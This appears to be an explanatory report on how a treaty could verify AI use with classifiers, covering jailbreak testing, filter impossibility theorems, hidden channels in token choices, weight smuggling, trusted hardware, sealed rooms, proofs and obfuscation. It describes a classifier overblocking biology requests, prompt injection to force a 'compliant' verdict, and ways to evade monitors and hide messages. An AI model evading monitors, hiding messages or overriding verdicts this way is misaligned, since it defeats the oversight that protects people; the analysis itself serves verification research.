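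In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system alongside live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, and it flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to defeat it, and found one serious failure and no universal jailbreak.

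| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The new design's clearest improvement is in compute, as the final system uses about 40 times less than the exchange classifier. Its refusal rate is 0.05 per cent, compared with 0.073 per cent for the version of the older design that Cunningham and colleagues built themselves. Anthropic often compares it instead with the 0.38 per cent figure from 2025. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The absence of universal jailbreaks also calls for some caution, because testers in the reward programme found none against the two-stage cascade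 either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### What these figures would mean for a treaty

Anthropic puts the overhead of the final system at about 1 per cent for one of its larger models, which supports Scher and Thiergart's estimate that running a classifier would cost less than 10 per cent as much as inference. For the reference fleet, a 1 per cent overhead would occupy about 2,000 chips.

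However, a verifier might have to do without the probe, the component that uses the least compute. Developers train a probe on one model's activations, so the verifier would need access to the internals of the inspected state's models, which that state would guard about as closely as its traffic. If the inspected state trained the probe itself, it could leave gaps in what the probe detects. The two-stage cascade avoids this problem because it reads only text. According to the ratios in the table, it uses about eight times as much compute as the final system, or roughly 8 per cent of the compute used for inference, which is still just within the estimate.

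The flag rate is a much bigger problem. If a treaty classifier flagged 0.05 per cent of the reference fleet's traffic, it would raise 8.5 million flags a day, almost all of them false. That is 500 times the 17,000 false flags a day in the earlier example, and far more than any committee could read. Government traffic could push the rate higher, because weapons laboratories and cyber defence units send many more requests near the boundary than ordinary customers do.

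The parties could reduce the number of flags by raising the threshold, but the classifier would then miss more violations. The parties could tolerate this better than a company can, because a company uses its classifier to block dangerous answers. Every miss may do harm, while a false positive merely annoys a customer. A treaty classifier blocks nothing, and each false flag exposes an innocent exchange to inspection. One miss matters less if a real violation takes many requests, since the classifier could flag another. The parties would therefore want a classifier that flags very little and is nearly always right when it does. Published tests show little about how well current classifiers perform at such a high threshold, because companies have no reason to use one.

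In 2026 Anthropic took the opposite approach and deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this range of blocked requests a *safety margin*. In one test reported in the system card, the model tried to build exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, a sensitivity of 99.3 per cent, though the model was doing nothing to hide its work.

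The flag came after an average of 27 turns, where a turn is one step in the model's work on the task. That might be late for a company that wants to prevent an exploit, but a verifier could accept the delay as long as the classifier tracks the whole session. If it classified each exchange separately, the exchanges might look like ordinary programming steps.

The drawback of the margin was clearest in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model blocked almost all biology requests at launch, since beneficial and harmful research can look alike. To make a live vaccine, for instance, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. In the weeks after the launch, Anthropic rewrote the rulebook to describe benign uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In August it reported about 85 per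 cent fewer biology blocks. The classifier still blocks much of virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic does not recommend the model for professional biology research.

Cybersecurity showed the same trade-off. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless programming. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for a later model, Fable 5.1, because it was better at cyberattacks. Fable 5.1's classifiers raise fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than the less capable Opus 5's.

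These improvements took only weeks, partly because users complained and outside researchers reported weaknesses. A verifier could not count on this help, since the inspected state would have no reason to report a weakness. The inspected state would also have to confirm after every update that the new program did not leak its secrets. A treaty classifier would therefore probably improve more slowly than a company's, even if both started from the same design.

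### When the suspect owns the model

The attackers in these tests, some of whom worked for Anthropic, only sent requests, as ordinary users do. They did not change the model or switch off the classifier. In response to Anthropic's restriction on AI research, Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, suggested instead that the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else keeps access (Fortune, 2026). A treaty would restrict the model's owner much as Howard proposed, but an owner, unlike an outside user, could change the model or switch off the classifier.

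Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that hide the content of an exchange, and found that both made the model less capable. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent correctly under normal conditions, 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under the other. That loss of capability gives some protection against outsiders, who have to use the model as it is, but a state that owns the model could train it to work well while hiding content this way, and might lose much less.

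*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that there are models and harmful prompts for which no filter can distinguish the harmful prompts from innocent ones, if the filter runs significantly faster than the model and has no access to its internals. The main theorem assumes that innocent prompts are varied enough and that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These puzzles are a cryptographic method of sealing a message quickly so that nobody can open it without a set amount of computation. The model has time to open a message sealed this way, but the filter does not. A treaty classifier that uses a small fraction of the compute of the inference it checks would be this kind of fast filter.

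Two further theorems cover cases in which the model cooperates with the person who writes the prompts. In one, they share a secret key. In the other, the writer uses the model's public key. These theorems assume only that one-way functions or public-key encryption exist, which are standard assumptions in cryptography. They also prove a stronger result, ruling out every filter that runs in polynomial time, which in practice covers any filter that would be practical to run, even one slower than the model. Ball and colleagues concede that such cooperation may be uncommon today. Under a treaty, it would be the normal form of cheating, because the same state would write the prompts and own the model.

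These three theorems concern filters that receive only the prompt. An exchange classifier also receives the answer, so a cheating state would have to disguise that as well. In a separate theorem about outputs, Ball and colleagues again assume time-lock puzzles and show that for every model there is another model, and a standard of harm, such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But Ball and colleagues choose the standard of harm as part of the proof, whereas a treaty would fix it in advance. The theorem is most relevant to outputs whose harm is hard to judge even when they are readable, such as their example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of customer. It is less relevant to a readable design for a weapon.

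The theorems show that some models defeat every filter of a certain kind, but not that a particular classifier will fail on a particular model. Ball and colleagues describe the model in their main proof as contrived, but they argue that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. The theorems do not cover activation probes, because these read the model's internals. If a model decodes a hidden request, some trace of the content may appear in its activations, but no theorem guarantees that a probe would find it, and the owner could retrain the model in ways that make the probe less reliable.

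In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reaches a similarly discouraging result by rating 20 mechanisms for governing AI while it is in use, 15 of which rest on technology that companies already sell. He considers how each would hold up against developers, operators, users and people who retrain a model, at three levels of resources. Against a state with large resources that operates the models itself, he rates 17 mechanisms inadequate and three partly effective: attestation by a trusted execution environment, cryptographic signatures on the actions that a model takes through other software, and limits on the number of requests. Output filtering, the closest of the 20 to a trusted classifier, is among the inadequate ones.

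Ansari's reason is that such a state can run models on its own machines, where no company's filters apply. His result is therefore mainly about coverage. It doesn't show that a classifier would fail to recognise a violation in the traffic it reads. The ratings are also one researcher's judgements, and they treat each mechanism separately, largely in the form that companies offer today, whereas a treaty could combine a classifier with inspectors and secured data centres. Ansari expects hardware controls and international agreements to fill the gap.

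### What the verifier could do about evasion

The most important countermeasure would be to control which models the inspected state may run. The proofs about shared and public keys require a model built to cooperate. If the parties registered the permitted models and could check that the data centres ran nothing else, a cheating state would have to evade the classifier with an ordinary model. The companies' test results would then be a better guide, although a state could spend far more than 1,736 hours on attempts. Checking which models the data centres ran would depend on the hardware and on attestation.

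A treaty could also require traffic to be readable and have the classifier flag anything it could not interpret. This would make crude concealment risky, but it would do little against messages hidden in ordinary prose. It would also cause false flags when a model handles compressed files, encrypted records or unusual programming languages.

The verifier could also recheck old traffic with a better classifier. Scher and Thiergart describe two mechanisms that would make this possible. One is to keep logs that a trusted verifier can consult later. In the other, which they call cryptographic escrow, a state commits to a full set of encrypted information at the start and reveals parts of it over time. To apply this to AI use, the inspected state would store its own exchanges and give the verifier a short fingerprint of each day's records, so that the state could not alter them afterwards. Some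 years later, both states would run an improved classifier on the old records, again releasing only a verdict. If an average exchange takes up 10 kilobytes, the reference fleet would produce about 170 terabytes a day, or 62 petabytes a year, which an operator with 200,000 AI chips could manage.

A state that wanted to cheat would then have to deceive classifiers that did not yet exist. This seems to be a real threat, since the figures from 2025 and 2026 show that Anthropic's classifiers improved considerably within a year. But a later classifier could not read properly encrypted text either, and it might find a violation only after the damage was done. The inspected state would also have to keep years of its most sensitive exchanges, which would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services.

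## How could both states know that the classifier saw all the traffic and reported truthfully?

A state could cheat without fooling the classifier, either by sending prohibited requests to chips that the classifier doesn't cover or by replacing it with a copy that always reports "compliant". So the verifier needs evidence that all the AI use reached the classifier (coverage), and that the agreed program ran and nobody altered its verdict (integrity). The inspected state needs to know that the equipment providing this evidence won't reveal its secrets. Researchers have worked out designs in some detail since 2024, and many of the parts are on sale, but nobody has demonstrated a complete system.

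### Sending all the traffic through the classifier

It is easiest to check that the classifier saw all the traffic if the model can run in only a few places, so Scher and Thiergart want to confine its weights to one or a few data centres. Security would have to stop even a data centre's own staff and government from copying the weights, and Scher and Thiergart think this would require international cooperation. The developer could also encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them, but this fails if someone physically extracts a chip's key. Another option is for a monitored data centre to perform a small but essential part of every calculation, such as one layer, while unmonitored chips do the rest. Inspectors then have far fewer chips to watch, but the owner might train a substitute for the missing layer. None of these measures can recall copies made before the treaty or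 weights that are already public.

The parties could also control the chips with FlexHEG devices, which would let a chip compute only after the classifier had approved the batch. This approval can cover only the inputs, so to cover the outputs too, the device would have to hold them back until the classifier had processed them. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that such devices would take two to five years, partly because manufacturers would have to mass-produce new hardware. If the devices resisted tampering, the verifier would not need to know where the chips were, because each device would enforce the rule wherever it was.

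Network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, could be ready sooner because technicians can add them to existing data centres. Stock exchanges already use taps to monitor trading, and telecom companies use them to carry out wiretap orders. Under a treaty, every line between the AI chips and the outside world would have a tap, which would send the verifier only hashes of the traffic. The verifier cannot reconstruct any text from the hashes, but they serve as commitments, so if it later asks for the traffic behind one, the inspected state cannot substitute something else.

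In the original proposal, the classifier processes everything. With taps, it could instead process a random sample some time later, in a place that both states control. This takes much less computation, but a violation outside the sample goes unnoticed. The two approaches can also be combined. The inspected state would run the classifier on all its traffic, using its own chips, and the verifier would have a sample re-run to check the declared verdicts.

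### One request from tap to verdict

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from MIRI, describes how such a system might work from end to end. It assumes the worst case, in which both states have the world's most capable hackers and can enlist all their own companies. The goal is a system in which neither state has to trust a digital chip that the other supplied.

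Suppose a government engineer in the inspected state asks a model to find flaws in the software that runs a power grid. The request travels to a *pod*, a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips whose only link to the outside is a monitored fibre-optic line. (With 300 chips in each, the reference fleet would have nearly 700 pods.) The answer leaves by the same line. The tap copies both in one stream of bytes with other users' requests, file transfers and maintenance traffic. It hashes the stream in groups of packets without detecting where one request ends and the next begins. Cankaya keeps the tap this simple because a device that runs no software gives hackers very little to attack.

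The hashes leave the tap through another fibre. A splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, sends the same light to both states. The inspected state recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. The inspected state also runs a relay that resends the signal with new timing, so that the tap cannot hide a message in the timing. A second splitter lets the verifier's equipment check that the relay has not changed the hashes. Both states can inspect the splitters under a microscope, and the glass has no circuits that could hide a malicious program.

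The inspected state keeps the traffic itself and writes a *manifest*, a list that matches each stretch of hashes to a request or file. The traffic could take up more storage than the 170 terabytes a day estimated earlier for the text of the exchanges, because chatbots often send each token in its own wrapper of about 200 bytes. If every chip in the reference fleet produced 2,000 tokens a second, the wrappers alone would come to about 7 petabytes a day. The inspected state could save most of this space if it could regenerate exact copies of the wrappers when asked.

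Some weeks later, the verifier picks a random set of hashes, which happens to cover the engineer's request. The challenge enters a sealed room inside the data centre through a line that carries data only inwards. The inspected state supplies the original bytes and a record of how the model computed the answer. The room contains computers from the verifier, the inspected state and a third party. Each one checks the bytes against the hashes, reassembles the request and the answer, and reruns the model to see whether it produces the same answer. After these checks, the classifier judges whether the exchange breaks the treaty. If the computers agree, the verdict leaves through another split line. A clean result might list only the challenged hashes, while a flag would identify the hashes of the suspect data.

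The process can also end without a verdict. If the inspected state cannot produce bytes that match the hashes, it has failed the challenge. If the re-run gives a different answer, the inspected state may have lied about the workload or how it ran the model, or there may be a technical fault. If the computers in the room produce different results, nothing leaves the room, and the discrepancy leads to an investigation.

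This design gives up some of the secrecy that Scher and Thiergart wanted. The inspected state sees every verdict, and its own computer runs the classifier. In return, the state can check directly that the verifier receives only the verdict.

### Why the repeated answer has to match exactly

Running the same model twice on the same request can give two different answers, even with all deliberate randomness removed, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 both times and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they process together. When two words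 are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

If the computers in the sealed room accepted answers that were merely close, the inspected state could use this tolerance to smuggle data past the taps. Wherever two words would both pass, it could pick one to signal a 0 and the other to signal a 1. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, put this hidden channel at about 0.1 bits per token, even with a good statistical check. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to

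200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

which is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

Under a ban on uses, a state would be more likely to smuggle out answers. A token can carry at most about 17 bits, so the channel could carry about 0.6 per cent as much text as the fleet openly produces. For the reference fleet, that is enough to carry the answers to about 100 million requests a day. This worst case assumes that every chip is fully occupied and that the inspected state controls every output. But even a thousandth of that capacity could carry the answers to about 100,000 requests a day, 100 times the 1,000 prohibited requests a day in the earlier example.

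Exact repetition would close this channel, because only one answer would pass. According to Cankaya, the inspected state would have to avoid some types of calculation whose order is unpredictable, and record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes just one whole number. Cankaya has also shown, for the small model Qwen3 4B, that software can reproduce an AI chip's rounding on different hardware, although the program is not yet optimised for speed. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that makes a large commercial model give identical results whatever the batch size, reportedly with little loss of speed. Exact repetition therefore looks achievable, but it would require rules on how the inspected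 state runs its models as well as on what it uses them for.

Taps also record only what enters and leaves a pod. A state could run a prohibited task inside and send out a very short result, such as which of two targets to attack. One defence is for the verifier to fill the pod's memory with random data, then request pieces from unpredictable positions and time the replies. If the pod returns every piece in time, it has no room for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that the test would take tens of minutes for a pod's working memory and hours for its disks, so it could only be run occasionally. The verifier would also have to rule out replies from a neighbouring machine, and Cankaya knows of no experiment that has told the memory of two servers apart in this way. Physical security would have to block other ways of sending data out of the building, such as radio signals or fluctuations on the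 power line.

### Data centres that nobody declared

None of these measures works if the inspected state has a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Taps and sealed rooms cover only the sites where inspectors have installed them, and Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared computing from the scope of their design.

For a ban on uses, the hidden site could be small. Each chip in the reference fleet answers about 85,000 requests a day, so 1,000 prohibited requests a day would take up about 1 per cent of one chip's time. A large model may need dozens of chips to run efficiently, but they would fit in a few racks. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips use about 130 megawatts. At that rate, 64 chips would draw about 83 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building could supply. Satellites that look for construction sites or waste heat would be very unlikely to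 find them.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking declared ones. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, so a state that defeats one may still be caught by another. One layer uses security features in the AI chips. Two more use external devices, either network taps or sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower protection, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

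The layers that rely on people matter most for hidden sites, because people have to build and run those sites. These three layers are also the closest to ready, since states have used them all before. Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to circumvent the chip features and external devices until research makes substantial progress. But they are also unsure how well the human layers would work, because whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well people lie.

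Several weak layers would add up to a strong system if they were independent. With six layers that each had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a hidden site, at least one would succeed about 88 per cent of the time. In practice, the chance would be lower because a government that can frighten whistleblowers into silence can also coach the people inspectors interview.

Baker and colleagues designed their layers to oversee the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. That scale suits rules on training or mass deployment, but a few dozen chips in an office building fall well below it. A treaty on uses would therefore have to depend more on securing the weights and on tracking chips from the factory onwards. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for data centres, because a secret chip industry would be very hard to build. But they estimate that the world had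 a few million high-performance AI chips in 2024, and inspectors would have to account for nearly all of them to rule out a hidden group of 64.

### Trusted execution environments, and why rivals would not trust the same chip

Even if all the traffic reaches the classifier, someone has to run it on a machine whose result both states accept. The most developed option is a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that vouches for its contents through attestation. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a *nonce*. The processor calculates a hash of the program that it is running and signs the hash and the nonce with a secret key built into the hardware:

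attestation = Sign(secret key; hash of the program, nonce)

The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the hash with that of the agreed classifier. The nonce prevents the inspected state from resending an old attestation. The signature can also cover the input and the verdict, which ties each verdict to a specific exchange.

This slows the models very little. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, ran language models in such an environment on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. Hashing each model took about a minute, once at the start, and attestation then added at most 0.18 per cent to the computing time. They cite earlier benchmarks in which the environment itself slowed models by less than 7 per cent. Large cloud companies already rent out such machines.

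Duddu and He assume, however, that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer. Intel and Nvidia are both American. If China were checking an American data centre, it would have to believe that no American agency had obtained the secret keys or persuaded a manufacturer to sign a false statement. If the United States were checking a Chinese data centre with the same chips, China would worry that a hidden backdoor was leaking its data, while the United States would worry that Chinese engineers, who would have the chips for years, had extracted a key and could sign anything. Cankaya considers it unlikely that rival states would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone their own.

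A jointly designed chip would not solve the problem, because the factory could still sabotage it. Researchers have shown that a chip can be sabotaged by changing only its dopants, the impurities that control how its transistors behave. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout the same, and Cankaya describes the change as nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear specialists had the same difficulty authenticating far simpler electronics.

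Attestation also depends on digital signatures, which are a form of cryptography. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name the algorithms, so it is not publicly known whether they include the ones used to sign attestations.

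### A sealed room with each state's own computers

Cankaya prefers the sealed room, where each state has to trust only its own computer. If the verifier's computer outputs a secret, that output will not match the output of the inspected state's computer and will not leave the room. If the inspected state's computer falsely reports "compliant", its output will not match that of the verifier's computer. The third party's computer makes deception harder still, provided the three machines have different suppliers and share little software, so that one flaw does not affect them all.

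The computers must also reach identical results, which is another reason for exact repetition. A classifier calculates a score and compares it with a threshold. If rounding put the score just above the threshold on one machine and just below it on another, the machines would classify the same innocent exchange differently.

Re-running a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complicated for either state to secure completely. Cankaya therefore has each state put its own small, simple computer in charge of the fast chips. Each small computer gives the chips the request but not the answer that the inspected state declared, and then compares the chips' answer with the declared one itself. A sabotaged chip has no declared answer to copy, so it can produce a match only by doing the calculation correctly.

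Cankaya wants the whole system, including the taps, to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Nobody has built a system that could confirm these targets are achievable. The sealed room might take up only three server racks, since it processes samples and can work slowly. Some of the system's principles have a long history. Aircraft and spacecraft use several computers that check one another, though mainly to catch faults rather than sabotage. A research prototype called TrustGuard held back a processor's output until a small separate device had checked the work, and that device needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

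The hard part is installing the room and keeping it sealed. Cankaya does not settle how the two states would install the computers securely, power them, or load new programs. The verifier's computer would have the inspected state's plain text in its memory, so a leak of even a few bits could matter. A deliberate failure could also send a signal, since the other side would notice that no verdict had come out. Each such failure reveals one bit, so the states would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

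### Zero-knowledge proofs

The inspected state could run the classifier itself and produce a zero-knowledge proof that it has an exchange matching a given commitment, and that the agreed classifier's verdict on that exchange is *compliant*. The verifier could check this proof without having a computer near the data and without learning anything else about the exchange. It would not need to trust whoever made the computer that ran the classifier, because the proof's security rests on mathematics.

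Producing such a proof for every request would take far too many chips. Cankaya's draft uses figures from a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, a chip can produce about 108 proofs a day. To cover every request in the reference fleet, the inspected state would need some 158 million chips, nearly 800 times the size of the fleet. With 100 chips, it could prove about 11,000 requests a day, or one in 1.6 million. A classifier can be much smaller than the model in that test. In zkLLM's tests, proving time grew roughly with the square root of the model's size, so a one-billion-parameter classifier might take less than four minutes per proof. That is still far too slow for all the traffic, but it could be fast enough for samples.

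Rounding causes problems for these proofs too, because they work with whole numbers while AI chips use rounded decimals. A proof therefore covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed, and the two results may not match. Cankaya describes reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside a proof as an open problem.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, reduce the time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small part of the calculation. A neural network consists of layers of units, and each unit's value depends on the values in the layer before it:

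aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

Here aⱼ is the value of unit j, the aᵢ are the values that feed into it, the wᵢⱼ are the model's weights, and φ is a fixed function. The inspected state would commit to all the values. The verifier would then pick a random unit in the last layer and check that its value follows from the layer before. Next, the verifier would pick one of the units that fed into that unit, check it the same way, and continue back to the input. Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking units at random, but found that the calculations of two different models often diverge only in the later layers, so a random check would usually land on a unit where nothing was wrong. A complete path has to connect the output with the real input, which a cheat cannot change.

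In experiments with an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, the method reliably detected a substituted model, and several natural ways of forging the values failed. But the formal guarantee applies only if the substitute behaves very differently from the agreed model. It does not cover the substitute a cheating state would want, which is a classifier that behaves normally on almost everything but misses one particular kind of attack. The method is also not zero-knowledge, because the inspected state must reveal the values the verifier checks. Anchuri and colleagues discuss ways to hide these values, which would require more computation.

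They also describe a method for settling a dispute between two computers, at least one of which is honest. A referee repeatedly narrows down the part of the calculation where the two first differ, until one step is left to check. If each round halved the search, a dispute over a billion-step calculation would take about 30 rounds. In the sealed room, this method could show which computer had made the error without repeating the whole calculation.

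### An AI model that both states choose

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model as the trusted third party. The participants agree on the model, its instructions, and the allowed inputs and outputs. In the paper's simplest example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth to each other. Each enters a number, and the model may answer only "first" or "second". Under a treaty, the instructions would define the prohibited categories, and the model could answer only "compliant" or "non-compliant".

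The model must also be *stateless*, meaning that it keeps no information from one case to the next. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a model built directly into hardware. The participants could compare an X-ray of the hardware with its blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power to erase its memory.

A language model has an advantage over cryptography because it can handle vague questions, such as whether a request has a military purpose, which would be very hard to express as a mathematical function. But for the same reason, nobody can fully prove that its answers are correct. Shumailov and colleagues call the model's guarantees heuristic and weaker than those of cryptography. They also point out that if the model is public, an attacker can practise against it in private until an attack works. Under a treaty, a public model would give the inspected state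 the same advantage as having a copy of the classifier.

Duddu and He built a working version in September 2026, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one test, the model was given a confidential document and answered questions about it while an attacker tried to make it reveal certain names and details. Without protection, the three models repeated the secret details in 57 to 100 per cent of attacks. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such attacks and added a second model to check each answer and a rewriting step to remove any secrets it found. The rate fell to about 1 per cent, or at most 3 per cent counting paraphrases. The protected models scored up to 5.3 percentage points lower on general knowledge and common-sense questions.

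A treaty classifier would need little of this protection, because a one-word verdict has no room for names and details. The speed figures are more relevant, because the second model's job of deciding whether a text breaks a rule is much like the classifier's. It took 8.6 seconds to check each answer, which the first model had written in two or three seconds. Running one such check on every request in the reference fleet would occupy about 1.7 million chips, although processing many requests together would reduce this considerably. A model that reasons at such length is therefore better suited to checking samples, or to rechecking exchanges that a faster classifier has flagged.

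The inspected state also writes the text that the model judges, so it could hide instructions there telling the model to answer "compliant". This is called *prompt injection*, and Cankaya lists resistance to it among the unsolved problems. Duddu and He tested whether attackers could extract secrets but did not test whether they could change a verdict.

Even if both states choose the model together, they still need hardware they can trust. Duddu and He ran their model in a trusted execution environment, so both states would have to trust Intel and Nvidia. Shumailov and colleagues add that the environments on Nvidia's H100 and H200 cannot ensure that data in the chip's memory stays confidential or that no data remains from earlier work, so operators have to isolate the machines and switch them off and on again.

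| Where the classifier runs | What the states must trust | Cost | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | The chip's manufacturer, its keys, and the chip's resistance to its owner | Less than 7% slowdown, plus less than 0.2% for attestation | On sale, but unproven against a state that owns the machine |
| Sealed room | Each state its own computer, plus splitters and seals that both can inspect | Target for the whole system: less than 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1% | Design only, largely from parts on sale |
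| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the proof software | About 803 chip-seconds per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model | Works in research, for samples only |
| Lightweight sampled proof | That nobody can forge a convincing set of values | Milliseconds per proof | Experimental, and reveals part of the calculation |
| Jointly chosen AI model | The model's judgement and the hardware it runs on | 8.6 seconds per check in the prototype | Prototype with small models |

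Between close allies, a trusted execution environment might be enough. For rivals, the sealed room looks more promising because neither side has to accept the other's chips. Cankaya would switch to zero-knowledge proofs only if they became practical. A trusted execution environment could still serve as a safeguard alongside the sealed room, since a cheating state would have to defeat both.

The states would also have to decide how many sealed rooms to build. With one in every data centre, the inspected state's data would never leave the building, but each room would be another place where the verifier's equipment handled secrets. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard, but the inspected state would have to send its most sensitive exchanges outside its own data centres.

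## Can the classifier be hidden from the state that has to run it?

In the sealed room, the classifier runs on the inspected state's own computer, so that state could study the program for as long as it liked. Scher and Thiergart wanted to *obfuscate* the classifier to prevent this, and compared the task to protecting a company's proprietary code. The comparison seems too optimistic, because a treaty classifier would have to be hidden from an intelligence service that has the machine in its own building, rather than from customers and competitors.

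A state that wanted to cheat and had a copy of the classifier could practise evading it in private, and the verifier would never see its failed attempts. If checking an exchange takes 8 per cent as much computing as answering it, one chip from the reference fleet could check about a million rewordings of a prohibited request a day. By comparison, Anthropic's testers made about 198,000 attempts in their whole test of the company's final system. A state that could read the weights could calculate, rather than guess, how each change of wording would affect the score.

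Shumailov and colleagues hesitate to use open models as judges for this reason, but they also note that a trusted execution environment pushes the parties towards open models, because full attestation requires sharing the code and often the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a similar conflict at a funding agency that scores applications with AI. Applicants would write for the model if the agency published it and the scoring rules, but if the agency published nothing, they could not tell whether it had used the rules it declared. In Bicakci's design, the agency keeps the model and rules secret, and protected hardware signs a record of which versions the agency used. The record does not prove that the judgement was right, which an inspected state would most want to know.

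### What cryptography can promise

The ideal is *virtual black-box obfuscation*, under which someone with the obfuscated program can efficiently work out only what they could also work out by sending inputs to the original and reading its answers. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first published in 2001) that no method achieves this for every program.

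The proof uses two programs that share two long secret numbers, α and β. Program C returns β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the answer is β. People who can only send inputs will practically never guess α, so to them C looks like a program that always returns 0. But anyone who holds a copy of C, however scrambled, can feed that copy to D:

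D(C) = 1

This reveals that C contains something hidden, which questions alone would not have revealed. Barak and colleagues then merge the two programs into one that no obfuscator can protect, even with unlimited computing time and only a single bit to hide.

They describe their counterexample as somewhat contrived, and the proof does not show that a treaty classifier would be impossible to obfuscate. It does show that no general obfuscation tool can give the verifier this guarantee.

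Cryptographers therefore turned to a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, or iO. Take two programs of the same size, C₀ and C₁, that give the same answer to every input. After obfuscation, nobody should be able to tell efficiently which of the two they have:

if C₀(x) = C₁(x) for every x, then iO(C₀) ≈ iO(C₁)

For almost two decades, every construction depended on assumptions invented for the purpose, and cryptographers broke several of them. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020; conference version 2021) built iO from four assumptions that already had a long history. Two concern the difficulty of solving equations with random errors.

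The construction is far too slow to use. *Obfuscation* (2026), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, explains that such schemes take more than λ¹⁰ steps, where λ measures the level of security and is usually 100 or 120, so they need at least 10²⁰ steps. His *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) reports that the estimated running time is longer than the lifetime of the universe. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) makes one step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster by its own estimate, but a different step now accounts for most of the computation. The design also relies on newer and less tested assumptions.

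Engineers have begun to build small versions. According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit took more than six hours and produced a 50-gigabyte result. PSE's *Machina iO*, the same team's roadmap, put the work at 10 per cent complete in the spring of 2026 and planned to reach 64-bit inputs in the third quarter, whereas an average exchange of 10 kilobytes is 80,000 bits long. A third approach, *local mixing*, repeatedly replaces small parts of a program with different parts that do the same job. In *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026), Buterin calls it a "wild and risky bet" without a mathematical proof of security, though its designers hope that AI can do decades of testing in a few years.

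Obfuscation is slow, and it also leaves the inspected state able to run the classifier on inputs and see the results. As Buterin points out, an obfuscated program can't prevent its user from copying it, so if the program shut down after a thousand queries, the state could start again with a fresh copy. Even perfect obfuscation would therefore let the state practise evading the classifier, although only by trial and error.

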